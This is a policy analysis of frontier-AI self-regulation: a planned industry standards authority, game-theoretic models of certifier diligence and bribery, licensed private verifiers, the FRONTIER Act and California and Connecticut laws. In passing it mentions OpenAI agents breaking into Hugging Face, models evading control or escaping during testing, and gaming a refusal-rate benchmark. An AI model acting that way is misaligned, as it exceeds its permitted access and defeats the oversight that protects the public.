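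Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted federal oversight of their planned standards authority, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The plan now leaves that oversight out, so the authority would differ greatly from FINRA, which answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the authority opens as planned, it will be frontier AI's first full self-regulatory organization.

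Dario Amodei's pledge to give outside evaluators employee-like access at Anthropic is part of the same approach. An evaluator working on site may hear about a cancelled test that documents are unlikely to mention. But the company can withdraw this access unless a contract prevents it.

### What a scandal costs

These arrangements rely on companies fearing damage to their reputations. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) measured how share prices changed when the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, fined a firm for misconduct. On average, the firms lost nine times as much in market value as they paid in fines. The size of the reputational loss was unrelated to the size of the fine, which suggests that investors were reacting to the misconduct itself.

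This is good evidence that reputational losses can be more severe than legal penalties. But share prices fell only when the misconduct hurt customers or investors, and did not react when a firm harmed people it did not trade with, for instance by helping criminals launder money. Trout made the same distinction between customers and strangers on theoretical grounds. Reputation may well protect the hospital's patients, but it probably does little for a power company that thieves attack with a stolen model. The losses were also smaller for larger firms, and several of the accord's signatories are very large.

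This evidence is also difficult to use in arguing against a public regulator, because a public regulator made the announcements. Most of the punishment came from the market, but only after an agency with legal powers had investigated and published its findings. It is hard to know whether investors would have responded the same way to an industry body's announcement, or whether an industry body would have made one.

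### When a finding is bad news about the finder

Núñez used models of hidden information, in which buyers do not know what kind of self-regulatory organization (SRO) they are dealing with, to study whether an SRO would disclose violations. In *A model of self-regulation* (2001), he found that an SRO has little incentive to look for violations or expose them.

As Lima and Núñez summarise the model, the SRO knows how much its diligence costs, but buyers do not. An SRO with low costs, perhaps because it employs good investigators, checks more, so its member cheats less. Buyers would therefore like to deal with a strict SRO, but they can observe only whether the SRO exposes anything.

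Suppose observers initially think a self-regulatory organization (SRO) is as likely to be strict as lax. If a strict SRO exposes a violation in 30% of years and a lax one in 50%, an exposure lowers the probability that this SRO is strict to 37.5%. If the rates are reversed, an exposure raises it to 62.5%. An exposed violation is therefore evidence that the SRO is lax whenever diligence deters so many violations that strict SROs expose fewer than lax ones.

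An SRO in that position covers up whatever it finds. Buyers know this, so they learn nothing from a clean record and still think the SRO is as likely to be strict as lax. Since findings are worth nothing to the SRO and looking for them costs money, even a strict SRO stops looking, and its member commits the largest violation it can. Private policing in this model therefore fails where it would have deterred the most. It works better in the repeated game, because findings can leak, and an SRO that fears leaks gains from having less to hide.

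If exposing misconduct improves the reputation of a self-regulatory organization (SRO), the SRO has a reason to investigate and publish what it finds. But *Autorregulación con la posibilidad de corrupción* (Núñez, Díaz and Vargas, 2003) explains that there is always another equilibrium in which exposure earns the SRO no credit, so it doesn't investigate.

Nobody has measured which case fits frontier AI. In a young field, the first thorough audits will probably find skipped tests and poorly secured servers at almost any developer, so for a few years a certifier that reports no problems should look less diligent than one that reports many. Once developers expect the checks, a finding could become embarrassing again.

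Núñez built a companion model in which buyers are unsure about the character of the members. When the SRO exposes one member, buyers think worse of the member it has not exposed, so in a broad range of cases the SRO again has no reason to investigate. Suppose a hospital thinks it equally likely that developers are all careful, each with a 10% yearly chance of a discovered violation, or all careless, each with a 50% chance. It puts the chance for any one developer at 30%. After the SRO exposes one developer, the hospital raises its estimate for each of the others to 43%. An SRO that lives on fees from all of them would therefore be reluctant to expose any.

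### Students in the regulator's chair

Lima and Núñez ran an experiment to test the model in which buyers are unsure about the SRO. It involved 204 students at the University of Chile, in 17 sessions of 12. In each round, six students played organisations, which could disclose or hide any poor service they found. The other six played the public, and each guessed whether one organisation was strict. Members of the public could earn about $6 for a correct guess, and organisations could earn the same if the guess was "strict", whether or not it was correct. Most sessions lasted 42 rounds, with new roles every six rounds. As with any credence good, the public never learned whether its guesses were correct.

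In some sessions, strict organisations found poor service 80% of the time and lax ones 20%. In the others, these figures were reversed. The experimenters told some groups which case they were in and left the rest to work it out. The table covers the 11 sessions that described the game in terms of organisations and service. The other six used coloured balls in a bowl.

| Who finds more poor service | Did players know? | Findings that organisations disclosed | Guesses of "strict" after disclosure | Guesses of "strict" after silence |
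|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict organisations | Yes | 88% | 84% | 12% |
| Lax organisations | Yes | 35% | 21% | 58% |
| Strict organisations | No | 73% | 65% | 37% |
| Lax organisations | No | 50% | 45% | 54% |

Students who knew the odds behaved much as the theory predicts. The main exception is the 35%, since the theory predicts no disclosure in that case. Lima and Núñez suggest that some players were experimenting or did not consistently follow the model's logic. Whatever the cause, some organisations disclosed when it was likely to cost them money, which is mildly encouraging for self-regulation.

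Hospitals are more like the students who did not know. In the first six rounds of those sessions, organisations disclosed 75% of their findings both when strict organisations found more and when they found less, and the public guessed "strict" after exactly half of the disclosures. The players learned slowly, and in the second half of the sessions organisations disclosed 78% of findings when strict ones found more and 49% when they found less. In the sessions with coloured balls, players who did not know the odds disclosed about half the time in both cases.

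Lima and Núñez conclude that the reputational incentives for effective self-regulation may be "inherently ambiguous and weak". The students in their experiment even had some advantages over real buyers, since they played dozens of rounds in under two hours and the gap between 80% and 20% is probably much wider than the gap between a good AI auditor and a poor one. The experiment provides less evidence about diligence, because the experimenters fixed how often each organisation found anything, so a student could hide a finding but could not decide to look harder.

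### Paying for silence

Members may also bribe the SRO to keep quiet. Núñez and colleagues added bribery to the model with a strict or lax SRO. When the SRO catches a member in a violation, it can expose the violation, which changes the value of the SRO's reputation by R and imposes a penalty T on the member. It can instead take a bribe, impose no penalty and tell nobody. The SRO gains from any bribe larger than R, and the member gains by paying anything less than T, so both can benefit from a bribe whenever T is larger than R. Harsher penalties therefore encourage bribery. If T is 100 and R is 30, for example, they might agree on a bribe of 65.

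With bribery, the self-regulatory organization (SRO) earns 65 from a finding instead of 30, which gives it more reason to look for violations, but the member has less reason to comply because it loses only 65 instead of 100. Núñez and colleagues find that the most likely equilibrium has more violations than there would be without bribery, along with cover-up and impunity. But in Núñez's 2007 version, even a bribed SRO exercises some diligence, and there are fewer violations than there would be without an SRO.

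Suppose that exposing a member's cheating would hurt the SRO's reputation, so that R is negative. An honest SRO then doesn't investigate, because it gains nothing from finding cheating. A corrupt SRO does investigate, because it can collect a bribe if it finds any, and the member cheats a little less because it may have to pay that bribe.

Even a corrupt certifier may therefore be better than none. But buyers in these models allow for the possibility that the SRO is covering something up. A hospital that fully trusted the certificate and dropped its own checks could end up worse off than one with no certificate. A developer could also bribe an AI auditor with next year's contract instead of cash.

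### A reputation with six owners

A shared reputation gives developers a reason to police each other, but it also tempts each of them to let the others pay for preventing scandals. Suppose that a scandal at any of the accord's six signatories would cost the group $600 million in lost business, split evenly. Better security would cost one company $30 million a year and cut its yearly chance of a scandal by ten percentage points. This would save the six an average of $60 million a year, but the company's own share would be only $10 million, so it does not spend the money. It would do so only if it bore more than half of the damage from its own scandals.

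Defenders of an SRO can use this example to support their case. If all six companies improved their security, each would spend $30 million and save $60 million, so they should all vote for a rule that requires it. This is a better argument for an industry body than its members' good character. But once the rule is in place, each company still does best by secretly breaking it while the other five obey, so the rule needs a diligent checker and a penalty of more than $20 million a year on average. The accord sets no penalties, and diligence is hard to obtain in all the models in this section.

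In Gan's model, three developers choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, but each gains from being first and bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In the main example, the developers race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 4.1%. If every developer instead had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the assumed level, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%.

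Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and assumed much of the rest, so these figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. The reasoning is still relevant to the accord, because even excellent audits that got every developer to spend more on safety would leave each as eager to rush as before.

### Checks that replace suspicion

Even a self-regulatory organization (SRO) that investigates can leave customers worse off, according to *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007). In its model, a customer hires an agent, such as a broker who fills share orders. When the result is bad, the broker may have cheated or just been unlucky. The customer can stop dealing with brokers who have a bad history, which has no direct cost but sometimes punishes the innocent, or pay for an expensive investigation that punishes only cheats. If the brokers form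 an SRO that runs its own investigations, they can gain while their customers lose, because those investigations crowd out the penalties that customers would have imposed through reputation.

Suppose a model reveals some of a hospital's patient records to strangers. Without a self-regulatory organization (SRO), the hospital might switch developers on suspicion alone, and a developer that knows this will guard even against lapses that no investigator could prove. With an SRO, the hospital may wait for the SRO's report, in which case the developer only has to avoid lapses that the SRO would find.

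Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a post reproduced by The Western Journal that the accord should give people more confidence in what each company is building. If that confidence grows faster than the care the companies take, the accord will have helped the companies and harmed their customers.

Regulation can replace or weaken the force of reputation, but it can also make use of it, according to an essay on the economics site ProMarket. The British fines seem to have made use of reputation, because the regulator gave the market new information. A private body could do the same by publishing its findings.

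### What defenders can offer

Much of the problem comes from secrecy, which an SRO could reduce by letting academics, insurers or customers read its files and sit in on its audits. In the repeated game, an SRO is willing to spend more on diligence when leaks are more likely. Evaluators who work inside a developer would probably help in the same way, since more people would know what had gone wrong. They would help less if the developer could redact what they write.

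*Governing AI Without Agencies* includes among its possible designs bodies that enforce their rules through membership, certification and access to markets. The heaviest penalty such a body can impose is expulsion, and its effect depends on whether outsiders care about membership. A small broker that cannot trade has no business left, but a large AI developer outside the Standards Authority could go on selling as before. If the authority expelled Google or OpenAI, it might damage its own standing more than the company's.

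Large customers could make membership matter. A bank or hospital chain with a big enough contract can demand a current certificate, specify the tests behind it and ask for the full report. Losing that one contract can hurt a developer, so the customer does not have to wait for other buyers to act. *Governing AI Without Agencies* suggests that the federal government could reinforce industry bodies by linking its purchases to benchmarks. This might well work, but a government that sets safety conditions for its suppliers is partly regulating them. Any customer will also bargain mainly for its own protection.

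The most encouraging precedent may be the British Takeover Panel, which polices the conduct of company takeovers. David Kershaw, in *Corporate law and self-regulation*, considers its success beyond dispute. He attributes much of it to the merchant banks' control over the writing of the original code and to the income the code brings investment bankers who work on takeovers. The bankers backed rules that made them money, which Kershaw calls "bribing the quarterback".

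Frontier AI has no obvious party to lead a push for strict certification. Guarding a model's weights properly costs a developer money, causes delays and earns it no fees. Specialist auditors and insurers would earn more under strict rules, but the companies planning the Standards Authority are developers.

### Competitors in one room

An industry body requires competitors to act together, which invites scrutiny under American antitrust law. A joint testing standard can burden a smaller rival. Expelling a member can look like a boycott, and an agreement to slow down is on its face an agreement to produce less. *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats antitrust as the central legal limit on self-regulation. It recommends transparent procedures, fair hearings for members and limits on what companies tell each other.

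On 18 September 2026, three days after OpenAI spoke publicly about the standards body, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Public statements may be weak evidence of an agreement. A standing body with minutes, a rulebook and penalties would give future plaintiffs much more evidence.

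The same report says Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers on the matter in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

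Guidance might be enough for shared tests and warnings about incidents. It would offer much weaker protection to a body that expelled a competitor, or to a common limit on speed, which is the measure that reduces risk most in Gan's model. The accord avoids the problem because it includes neither expulsion nor a speed limit. Only the government could grant a waiver broad enough to cover them, and it would almost certainly ask to see how the companies used it.

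## The case for competing private verifiers licensed by government

A government that does not trust an industry to police itself can license several private verifiers, tell them what they must achieve and require each developer to hire one, instead of doing all the checking itself. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed this in 2019 under the name "regulatory markets". *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) sets out the current version.

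### How a regulatory market works

The government starts by choosing an outcome. For self-driving cars, this might be a maximum accident rate, or a looser principle such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. Companies and nonprofits apply for licences to act as verifiers by showing that their methods would achieve the outcome. Every developer in the field must then hire a licensed verifier, but it can choose which one and switch later. The verifier sets requirements for its clients, monitors them and may fine them if the government has authorised it to. The government checks the results, and can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of a verifier whose clients fall short.

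Verifiers are meant to compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, since all of them have to achieve the same outcome. Suppose one verifier inspects by hand for $5 million a year, and a rival has built software that does the job equally well for $2 million. Developers will prefer the software, which gives verifiers a reason to invent better tools. But a verifier could also charge $2 million because it checks less, and some developers would prefer that even more. The market therefore works only if the government can tell whether a verifier charges less because it has better tools or because it is careless.

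Hadfield and Clark think governments have a technical deficit. Legislatures and agencies cannot turn broad goals into technical requirements as fast as AI changes, and engineers on public salaries have little to gain from inventing new ways to regulate. A market of private verifiers would let investors and former AI company staff profit from inventing them.

Industry has what Hadfield and Clark call a democratic deficit, because engineers and executives whom voters cannot remove now make many of the decisions about how much danger or discrimination to accept in exchange for faster progress. Auditors under the White House accord judge a company by its own intentions, whereas a licensed verifier would have to satisfy the government's aims.

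The technical deficit may be smaller in some countries than others. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for generative AI that a standards body drew up under state authority. It requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Nobody yet knows how this affects the cost and quality of Chinese systems. A developer could presumably pass by training its model on similar questions, whereas a verifier whose licence depended on how much misuse actually occurred would have a reason to check for problems the test doesn't cover.

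A verifier could hold licences in several countries. A developer could then satisfy that one verifier instead of a different agency in each country, and each government would still decide which verifiers to license. This would not require the United States and China to agree on a common standard.

### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Developers in a regulatory market must hire a verifier. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball proposes a voluntary system that rewards developers for taking part. A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish safety standards and audit each participating developer once a year. A certified developer would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when somebody else misused its model to cause harm.

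Ball compares AI to the telephone network. If a fraudster cheats thousands of people by phone, the victims cannot sue the phone company. Lawsuits against AI developers would also leave judges and juries without AI expertise to write the first safety standards, in whatever order the cases arrived. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims, who receive only about half of the money courts award.

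The protection does not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or one whose own model escapes during testing and harms people. A hospital could still sue over a wrong dose, since it did not misuse the model. It is less clear whether the protection covers theft. Ball mostly writes about misuse by customers or users, but the proposal's outline covers "misuse by others", which could include thieves who copy a model's weights and use them to attack a power company. If it does, the power company might have to prove gross negligence to recover anything.

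This is a serious drawback, because liability matters most when the victims are strangers to the developer. Ball's exchange makes people safer only if the certifier's checks prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have. Ball also suggests weaker versions, such as ending the protection above $500 million in property damage, or presuming that a certified developer took reasonable care but letting victims try to prove otherwise. These versions seem better suited to catastrophic harm, since they would keep some legal pressure on developers where a lax certifier could do the most damage.

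Ball's safeguard against lax certifiers is collective punishment. If the commission revokes a certifier's licence, all of its clients lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Suppose a lenient certifier would save a developer $10 million a year, and the protection is worth $200 million. The developer should avoid that certifier if choosing it would raise the yearly chance of revocation by more than five percentage points. But the commission may hesitate to revoke a licence, because with about six leading developers, doing so could expose a third of the industry to lawsuits at once.

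### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed attempt to put licensed verifiers into law is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a U.S. House bill whose lead sponsor is Representative Jay Obernolte. The text is dated 22 July 2026, and Congress has not passed it.

Only "very large" frontier developers would have to retain a verifier, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, have taken in more than $5 billion over the previous three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A company with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending would need only a yearly audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. Very large developers would need both the audit and the verifier.

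The developer would choose its verifier from those licensed by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill does not state who pays the verifier, but the developer presumably would. The bill forbids fees that depend on the results of the yearly audit, but its section on verifiers contains no such ban, so it would be up to the Under Secretary to add one to the rules on conflicts of interest. Those rules would have to make verifiers report their sources of funding and examine their staff and leaders for ties to AI companies. The Under Secretary could license only applicants that had shown their independence from the industry.

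The verifier would assess whether the developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by helping to make weapons, committing serious crimes without human oversight, or evading control. Safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk of a catastrophe.

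Under that test, a more valuable model could be more dangerous and still pass. Suppose a model would bring society $300 billion in benefits but had a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. Its expected damage is $100 billion, so on a literal reading it passes. Verifiers would also have to estimate a model's benefits, which is a strange task for specialists in safety testing, and their clients would supply them with optimistic figures.

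The reporting rules are stronger. A verifier would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The certifier in Núñez Errázuriz's game can keep its findings secret, but under the bill a verifier would break the law if it knowingly left a material finding out of a report. It could still avoid having findings by not looking for them.

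The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its application was misleading, it strayed seriously from its approved methods, those methods became obsolete, it lost its independence, or it neglected its legal duties. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had verified failed the safety standard, unless it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

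A verifier would have little to lose except its licence, because the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A small verifier could never pay for a catastrophe, and might not find an insurer without this protection. But Hadfield and Clark mention a similar protection when they explain how credit rating agencies failed before the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies faced neither liability for their errors nor formal government oversight. The bill would add government oversight, so its success depends heavily on how willing the Under Secretary is to revoke licences.

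The Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, would also review the verifier market for Congress each year. The review would cover the number of licensed verifiers, whether they could meet demand, what kept new ones from entering the market and how independent they were from AI companies. The first review would be due within a year of the bill becoming law. Developers would not have to retain a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client, so the market might still be very small at the first review.

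### Connecticut and California

States have moved faster than Congress, but their programmes require much less of developers. Connecticut enacted a broad AI law in May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). The official analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) places the state's verifier programme in section 33 of Senate Bill 5, which became Public Act 26-15, though Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, announced it as part of House Bill 5222.

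Connecticut's pilot programme will test whether private verifiers can help ensure that companies obey state laws on AI and data privacy. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers, and a research institute will evaluate the results. Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* reports that the pilot will last four years and let companies earn seals of approval. It begins on 1 July 2027, according to the auditing firm BABL AI (2026). Fathom describes it as voluntary.

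California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two AI laws on 9 September 2026. Senate Bill 813 is now Chapter 179 of the state's 2026 statutes, though some accounts list it as having failed. An earlier version, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have created a new AI standards commission, but the signed law gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency. Assembly Bill 1405, now Chapter 178, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive.

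GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text, which requires the agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, its criteria for designating verifiers and its procedures for suspending them. Verifiers may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the fee may not depend on the result. They must report to the state every year on their methods and on changes in their funding and governance, but they do not have to report whether their clients' systems turned out to be safe.

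SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An audited developer can show a court that it took some care, but it gets far less protection than Ball proposed. A hospital that required an audit before buying would probably give developers a stronger reason to take part than the law does.

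The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in several areas, including independent verification, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. California's and Connecticut's programmes might survive, since neither places duties on developers. States probably could not later make verification compulsory for frontier developers.

### Why paying for violations fails

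A government could also give verifiers an incentive by paying them, but rewarding them for each violation they catch fails completely in the regulatory market modeled in *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023).

Each verifier in the model decides whether to be diligent or idle. Diligence reduces its payoff by 1 and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while an idle verifier avoids that reduction but never catches one. The companies see how diligent the verifier is before they act, as the developer does in Núñez Errázuriz's game. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its verifier is diligent.

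The companies compete in pairs to be first with a new AI system. In the main example, a company that cheats on safety works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60% chance of a disaster that destroys its winnings. Two safe companies can each expect a payoff of 49. If the verifier is idle, a company that cheats against a safe rival can expect 60, so both are tempted to cheat, but if both do, they can expect only 30 each. A diligent verifier slows any company it catches to half the safe speed. Cheating against a safe rival then has an expected payoff of 44, less than the 49 from staying safe, so both companies stay safe.

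Society therefore wants verifiers to be diligent. Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay for diligence. A "bounty incentive" pays the verifier for catching unsafe companies. A "vigilant incentive" pays every verifier, but the government takes the money back if it discovers unsafe companies the verifier missed. The table gives the verifier's profit under each scheme when the payment is 1.2.

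| How companies behave | Bounty, diligent verifier | Bounty, idle verifier | Vigilant, diligent verifier | Vigilant, idle verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the verifier is diligent | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, an idle verifier always does better than a diligent one, partly because the payment is small. With a 60% chance of earning 1.2, a diligent verifier cannot cover its costs even when every company cheats. But a larger bounty would not solve the problem. At a payment of 10, a diligent verifier would make a profit of 5 as long as companies kept cheating. Companies that can see it working would stop, so it would catch nobody and lose 1. Verifiers then learn to be idle, and the companies go back to cheating.

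A verifier's reputation can have the same effect as a bounty. Bova and colleagues warn against rating verifiers by how much unsafe behaviour they report, especially if good ratings bring in work. A verifier that deterred its clients from unsafe behaviour would have little to report and would get a poor rating. Bounties might also tempt verifiers to exaggerate or invent violations.

Vigilant incentives reward deterrence. When companies behave only because the verifier is diligent, the verifier keeps its payment and makes 0.2. If it were idle, they would cheat, the government would reclaim the money, and it would make nothing. Diligence is then worthwhile as long as

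g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

where g is the payment, r_l − r_h is the extra cost of diligence and p_l is the chance that an idle verifier catches an unsafe company anyway. With a cost of 1 and an idle verifier that catches nobody, g has to exceed 1. If an idle verifier caught half of the unsafe companies, g would have to exceed 1.33.

The table's first row shows a remaining weakness in the scheme. If companies have become safe out of habit, an idle verifier makes 1.2 and a diligent one only 0.2. Verifiers then become less diligent, some companies notice, and cheating returns. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 verifiers and 50 companies that mostly copied their more successful peers and occasionally tried something new. Many verifiers, but not all, became diligent when it mattered.

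### How far the result reaches

Bova and colleagues varied the speed of unsafe companies from 1 to 5 times that of safe ones, and the risk of disaster from 0 to 100%. The penalties they tested ranged from removing an unsafe company's speed advantage to shutting it out. In their model, welfare rises sharply once the payment to verifiers passes 1, but falls again if the payment is too high, because verifiers then slow companies down even where speed is worth the risk. For the same reason, a detection rate of about 60% works better than a much higher one.

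A verifier can catch too many violations in the basic model because "welfare" there means only the companies' own welfare and excludes harm to anyone else. At a speed advantage of 1.5, cheating is both tempting and bad for the companies only if the risk of disaster is roughly between 33% and 78%. At a speed advantage of 4, the range is about 75% to 92%. Bova and colleagues use language models as an example, with a speed advantage of around 4 and a risk of around 50%, which is below that range. They conclude that a regulatory market would mostly slow useful work.

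The conclusion changes if unsafe AI also harms the public. When that harm equals 20% of the benefits of getting the AI sooner, regulatory markets do far more good, and excessive regulation is no longer an important concern. This assumption fits frontier AI better, since the public could bear much of the harm.

Bova and colleagues also compare the market with a government agency that inspects companies itself and is as good as private verifiers at catching cheating. The agency deters all the cheating that is bad for the companies. It does worse overall because it also punishes companies when speed is worth the risk, whereas private verifiers stop investing if they cannot deter anybody. The private verifiers' advantage is smaller the less one worries about excessive regulation. However, Hadfield and Clark would dispute the assumption that the agency is as skilled as the verifiers.

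The FRONTIER Act uses something close to a vigilant incentive. A verifier would keep its licence and income unless the AI models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, and it would earn no bonus for finding many violations. Unlike in the model of this incentive, the verifier's income would presumably come from the developer, which may prefer a less demanding verifier.

### Judging verifiers by catastrophes

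Vigilant incentives require the government to discover what a verifier missed. In the model, it always does. If it instead discovers missed violations with probability d, and an idle verifier never catches anyone, the idle verifier keeps its payment with probability 1 − d. Diligence is then worthwhile only if the payment is more than the cost of diligence divided by d. If diligence costs $2 million a year and the government discovers one missed violation in ten, the payment must be more than $20 million a year. The leak probability in Núñez Errázuriz's game has much the same effect as d.

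For self-driving cars, d could be high because accidents are frequent and visible. An agency could compare verifiers by their clients' accident rates within months. But the catastrophes in the FRONTIER Act are supposed to be extremely rare. Suppose a diligent verifier keeps each client's chance of a catastrophe at 0.2% a year, while a lax one lets it rise to 2%. If each verifier has two clients, the diligent one has a 96% chance of a clean record after ten years, and the lax one still has a 67% chance. An agency that relied on outcomes would usually be unable to tell them apart after a decade. If a catastrophe did happen, the agency could revoke the verifier's licence only after people had been hurt.

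Delay makes this worse, because thieves might copy a model's weights this year and use them three years later, when the verifier that overlooked the weak security has new owners or has closed. A catastrophe could also end the whole system, as Hadfield and Clark recognise, because legislators under pressure might start dictating methods themselves.

Hadfield and Clark reply that a government can judge a verifier's methods before anything goes wrong. Their example is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to see whether they can get dangerous help from it. A government worried about biological weapons would appoint a group of experts to license red-teaming companies. The experts would ask whether a company's tests justify high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins, even under the best known attacks. They would re-examine the companies often and replace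 this general standard with more specific requirements as they learned. A company could lose its licence for outdated tests even if no terrorist attack had taken place.

The FRONTIER Act would also allow the government to act before a disaster. A verifier could lose its license because of its methods, and the Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time to check earlier findings. A verifier that discovered an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use.

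This reply is convincing about timing, but it reintroduces the technical deficit. Experts can't judge whether a test covers the best known attacks without knowing those attacks, and the government was supposed to lack people with that knowledge. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need their own technical staff and proper funding. They argue that the job would be smaller, because an agency might oversee five or ten verifiers instead of 1,000 companies. Verifiers would also have a reason to report rivals that won clients by cheating. Recognising a good test is also probably easier than inventing one.

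The argument from numbers is much weaker for frontier AI, where the White House accord has only six signatories. An agency would save almost no work by overseeing five verifiers instead of six developers. Hadfield and Clark themselves warn that two or three developers could not support a competitive market for verification, because each verifier must have several clients and face a real risk of losing them.

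Verification is also expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI supplied the credits free, which created a potential conflict of interest, but a new verifier might struggle to pay that much itself. If costs like these left room for only three verifiers with two clients each, revoking one licence would send two of the world's leading developers to the other two verifiers, which might not have the staff to take them. An official who suspected a verifier of laxity, but had no catastrophe to cite as evidence, would therefore have a strong reason not to revoke its licence.

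## How a parallel public regulator changes a certifier's incentives

An official who can revoke a licence only after a catastrophe has little influence over a lax certifier. A regulator that works alongside the certifiers all year can gather evidence sooner. Núñez Errázuriz added such a regulator to his repeated game, letting it either examine the SRO or inspect the SRO's members itself. Examining the SRO makes it more diligent or has no effect on its diligence. Inspecting the members usually reduces violations, but it can also make a diligent SRO become less diligent.

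### Examining the certifier

In the base game, an SRO hides any violations it finds, and its only concern is that they will leak. Suppose a public regulator can read the SRO's internal reports, attend its meetings and interview its staff. The regulator will find and publish some of the hidden violations. It doesn't need to know how to detect a violation such as a skipped security test, because the SRO has already done so. In the model, this regulator raises γ, the probability of a leak.

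In the worked example, the SRO chooses diligence at yearly costs up to 18.9 when γ is 0.2, and up to 29.2 when γ is 0.6.

An SRO whose diligence costs 20 a year would therefore welcome this kind of regulator, as Núñez Errázuriz argues, because the SRO could earn the premium for being trusted. The premium it expects to earn before its first exposure is worth 305 today, after subtracting the cost of diligence. A hospital can now learn something from a clean record, because an outsider has looked through the files.

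An SRO that buyers already trust has less to gain from a public regulator. If diligence costs only 10, the SRO is diligent even at γ = 0.2, and its income from being trusted is worth 584. At γ = 0.6 it would be exposed three times as often, and the same income would be worth 344. Núñez Errázuriz expects buyers to pay more once the regulator has made the SRO work harder, but in this example the premium would have to rise from 100 to about 163 to make up the loss. Certifiers that nobody trusts yet therefore have the most to gain from a regulator. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has no record, so its founders may have given up something valuable when they dropped federal oversight from the plan.

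A public regulator doesn't help if diligence makes discoveries more likely, because the SRO's best choice is then to do nothing, whatever the value of γ. An idle certifier may also have no buried violations in its files for the regulator to publish. A regulator that reported only buried violations would give that certifier a perfect record, so the regulator would also have to report how much work the certifier had done. Núñez Errázuriz describes his regulator as investigating the SRO's effort, but his equations count only the violations the regulator uncovers.

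### Inspecting the developers

A regulator can also look for violations itself, through random checks or by collecting complaints. Complaints can be useful even for a credence good because, as Núñez Errázuriz points out, buyers can hold evidence without recognising it. A hospital that blamed a wrong dose on bad luck could still report it, and a regulator with 40 such reports might suspect that the developer had skipped some testing. The regulator needs far more expertise for this than for reading the SRO's files.

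Write q(x) for the chance that the regulator finds and publishes a violation of size x. The developer now chooses x to maximise

x − [p(x, y) + q(x)]T

where p is the SRO's chance of discovery, y is its diligence and T is the penalty. The developer stops increasing its violation when px + qx = 1/T, where px and qx are the rates at which the two chances rise with x. Without the regulator, px alone had to reach 1/T. It now has less far to rise, so the developer stops sooner. For any given level of diligence, the violation is smaller than before.

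The SRO's yearly chance of exposure becomes γp + q. Núñez Errázuriz adds the two terms because he assumes that a leak and a regulator's finding never both count, since whichever comes first drives buyers away. The SRO now has a reason for diligence that the base game lacked, because diligence makes its member more careful and so reduces the chance that the regulator will find something. This reason applies even if the SRO's files never leak, a case in which it would otherwise never be diligent.

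If the SRO was idle before the regulator arrived, violations always fall. In some cases the SRO stays idle and the developer is more careful only because it fears the regulator. In others the SRO becomes diligent too, and violations fall further.

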